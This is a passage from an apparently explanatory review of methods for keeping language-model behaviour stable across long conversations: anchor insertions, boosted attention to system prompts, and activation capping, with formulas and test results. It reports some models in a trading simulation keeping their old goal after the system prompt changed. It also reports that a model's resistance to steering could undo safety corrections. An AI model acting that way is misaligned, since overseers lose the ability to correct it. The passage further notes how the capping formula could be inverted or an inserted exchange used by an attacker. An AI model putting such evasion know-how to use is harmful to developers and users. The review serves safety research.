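But the anchor nearly dictates the answers to the test. It states that the model has no aesthetic preferences, and the test questions are about the model's favourite programming language and the code it finds most beautiful, so the model can score well by following the anchor. Claude Opus 4.1, which had not drifted, scored about 0.9 after both the real session and the filler text, but 2.77 with the anchor. In that case the anchor imposed a new manner rather than restoring an earlier one.

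Output formats that the anchor never mentions are a harder test. Claude Sonnet 5 met four strict format requirements in 82.1% of cases without an insertion. With the anchor, the rate was 95.0% immediately and 85.4% about 100 messages later. With the unit-conversion placebo, it was 97.1% and 81.7% at the same points. The anchor's effect on formatting was mostly temporary, while its effect on what the model said about itself lasted. If the anchor's formatting advantage decayed exponentially from 12.9 points to 3.3, it halved about every 50 messages, though both figures are uncertain by several points.

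The messages between the anchor and the later test came from recorded sessions, so the tested model could not carry the effect forward through its own replies. The effect must have come from the anchor itself, which was still in the context. In a live session, the model's replies might reinforce the anchor, or compaction might remove it.

### Extra attention to the system prompt

Instead of repeating an instruction, software can make the model attend to it more. Li and colleagues proposed an early version of this idea in 2024. If the system prompt receives a share π of the attention, their method raises the share to

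π^k, with k between 0 and 1,

and scales down the attention to everything else. With k = 0.5, a share of 25% becomes 50%, and a share of 4% becomes 20%. The boosted share still falls as the conversation grows, but by a factor of 2.5 instead of 6.25.

In 16-turn conversations with LLaMA2-chat-70B, boosting attention to the system prompt worked better early in the conversation, and repeating the prompt worked better late. The comparison used settings that lowered accuracy on exam questions by about the same amount. This result fits the formula, because repetition puts a new copy of the instruction near the end of the context, while the boost makes up for only part of the lost attention. With both methods, stronger settings made the model follow its instruction better but answer fewer exam questions correctly.

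In a more recent test by Xiang, a model with 0.5 billion parameters was supposed to answer only in French. Extra attention raised the share of 2,048-token answers entirely in French from 31% to 94%. The gain was much smaller in eight-turn conversations with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, where the share that stayed in French throughout rose from 78% to between 84% and 91%. Each setting had only 32 conversations, so this gain amounts to two to four conversations and could be chance.

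When Xiang forced the larger of these models to write answers of a fixed length, the boost also raised the share of answers that discussed the instruction itself in their second half, from 19% to between 56% and 69%. Much of that text was filler written after the story had ended.

### Acting only below a threshold

Activation capping, introduced by Lu and colleagues in January 2026, changes the model's internal state only when it moves too far from the assistant end of their Assistant Axis. If v is the axis, scaled to length one, and ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of the activation h along it, the software replaces h with

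h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where τ is the lowest position allowed. With τ = 5, an activation at position 3 moves up to 5, and one at position 7 stays where it is. The software checks every token, in eight neighbouring layers of Qwen 3 32B and 16 of Llama 3.3 70B.

Lu and colleagues tested 1,100 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers by giving the model a different persona. Capping reduced the share of harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. With that reduction, a model that gives harmful answers to 80% of such prompts would still do so for about 32% of them. They also used these tests to choose the layers and the threshold, so the reduction may be smaller on new prompts.

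The cap probably acts on ordinary answers too. Lu and colleagues set the threshold τ at the 25th percentile of positions in a large set of answers, most of them in assigned roles, and report that the average ordinary assistant answer lies at about the same level. Many ordinary answers must therefore fall slightly below τ, where the correction is small.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* shows the advantage of this selectivity. One of its methods reflects activations below the threshold to the same distance above it, so with a threshold of 5, an activation at 3 moves to 7 and one at 4.9 moves to 5.1. Uniform steering would push both by the same amount, along with every activation already above the threshold. All the methods worked against the malicious system prompts, but uniform steering reduced general capabilities most. In conversations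 with five or ten replies, it also caused much more repetition than the threshold methods.

A control of this type depends on its measurement. Capping would not correct a change in behaviour that leaves the position above τ, and Ding and colleagues found in their steering test that restoring the position doesn't always restore the visible manner.

### Stability can also prevent correction

A model that returns to its usual manner after a disturbance may also return to it after a deliberate correction. This tendency helped when Lu and colleagues told Qwen 3 32B to play a dealer in inside information. After the user had asked for several ordinary explanations, the model's activations moved back into the assistant range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the attempts. The same tendency may have made the simulated students' symptoms fade in Leins and colleagues' conversations,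 where the developer wanted the unusual persona to last.

Each of these controls can serve a bad aim as well as a good one. Replacing "min" with "max" in the capping formula would hold a model away from the assistant end instead of near it. An inserted exchange that still has an effect 100 messages later could come from an attacker. The tailored reminders used the student's first four turns as their target, so they would also preserve a persona the model had played wrongly from the start. A model's own resistance to steering could also undo a developer's safety correction.

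Controls that need constant renewal are easier to withdraw. A developer can switch off a cap, and only the text written under it remains. If a behaviour sustains itself through the text, the developer has to edit the context or push hard in the other direction. Developers should therefore test how well the behaviour a control produces survives unrelated text, and how quickly it changes when an authorised person gives a new instruction. Some models in the trading simulation would have failed the second test, because they kept to their old goal after the system prompt changed.

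### What a durability test needs

The first requirement for testing whether a control lasts is to run the conversation long enough. If an effect loses 10% of its strength per turn, only 12% remains after 20 turns, and almost any experiment would detect the drop. At a loss of 1% per turn, 82% remains. A control that initially raised compliance by 30 percentage points would then raise it by 24.5, and detecting that difference takes several hundred conversations per group. After 100 turns, only 37% of the effect would remain, which is much easier to distinguish from a permanent effect. For a control that acts at every token, researchers need to measure behaviour late in the conversation both while the control is on and after they switch it off.

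The test also needs pairs of unperturbed runs, to measure the stochastic floor, and a neutral insertion of the same length and form. Ding and colleagues used such insertions as placebos. Without them, the general reset would have looked like an effect of the anchor's content.

Finally, the old context has to change as it would in real use. The model should write its own replies after the intervention, so that those replies can reinforce or weaken the effect, and the software should summarise or delete old messages as usual. Researchers could make four copies of a session at the same point and insert the control in one, a placebo in another and nothing in the other two. Each copy would continue for 100 turns. At several points, the researchers would put test questions to temporary copies of each session, as Ding and colleagues did.

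The tests described here each meet some of these requirements.

| Control | Longest wait after it stopped | Compared with | What followed the intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal reminders | A few turns | Runs without reminders | Live conversation |
| Persona reminders, fixed schedule | At most seven turns | Runs without reminders | Live conversation, with each reminder deleted after one reply |
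| Inserted exchange | About 100 messages | No insertion, and placebos | Recorded messages |
| Extra attention | None, always on | Runs without it | Live conversation of 8 or 16 turns |
| Steering below a threshold | None, always on | Unsteered runs | Live conversation of 5 or 10 replies |
| Activation capping | None, always on | Uncapped runs | Single answers, and replayed user messages |

The test of the inserted exchange comes closest to measuring a long-term effect. It used a long wait and good placebos, but the tested model did not write the messages that followed the exchange. In the tests of persona reminders, the models did write their own replies, but the next reminder arrived before anyone could measure a long-term effect.
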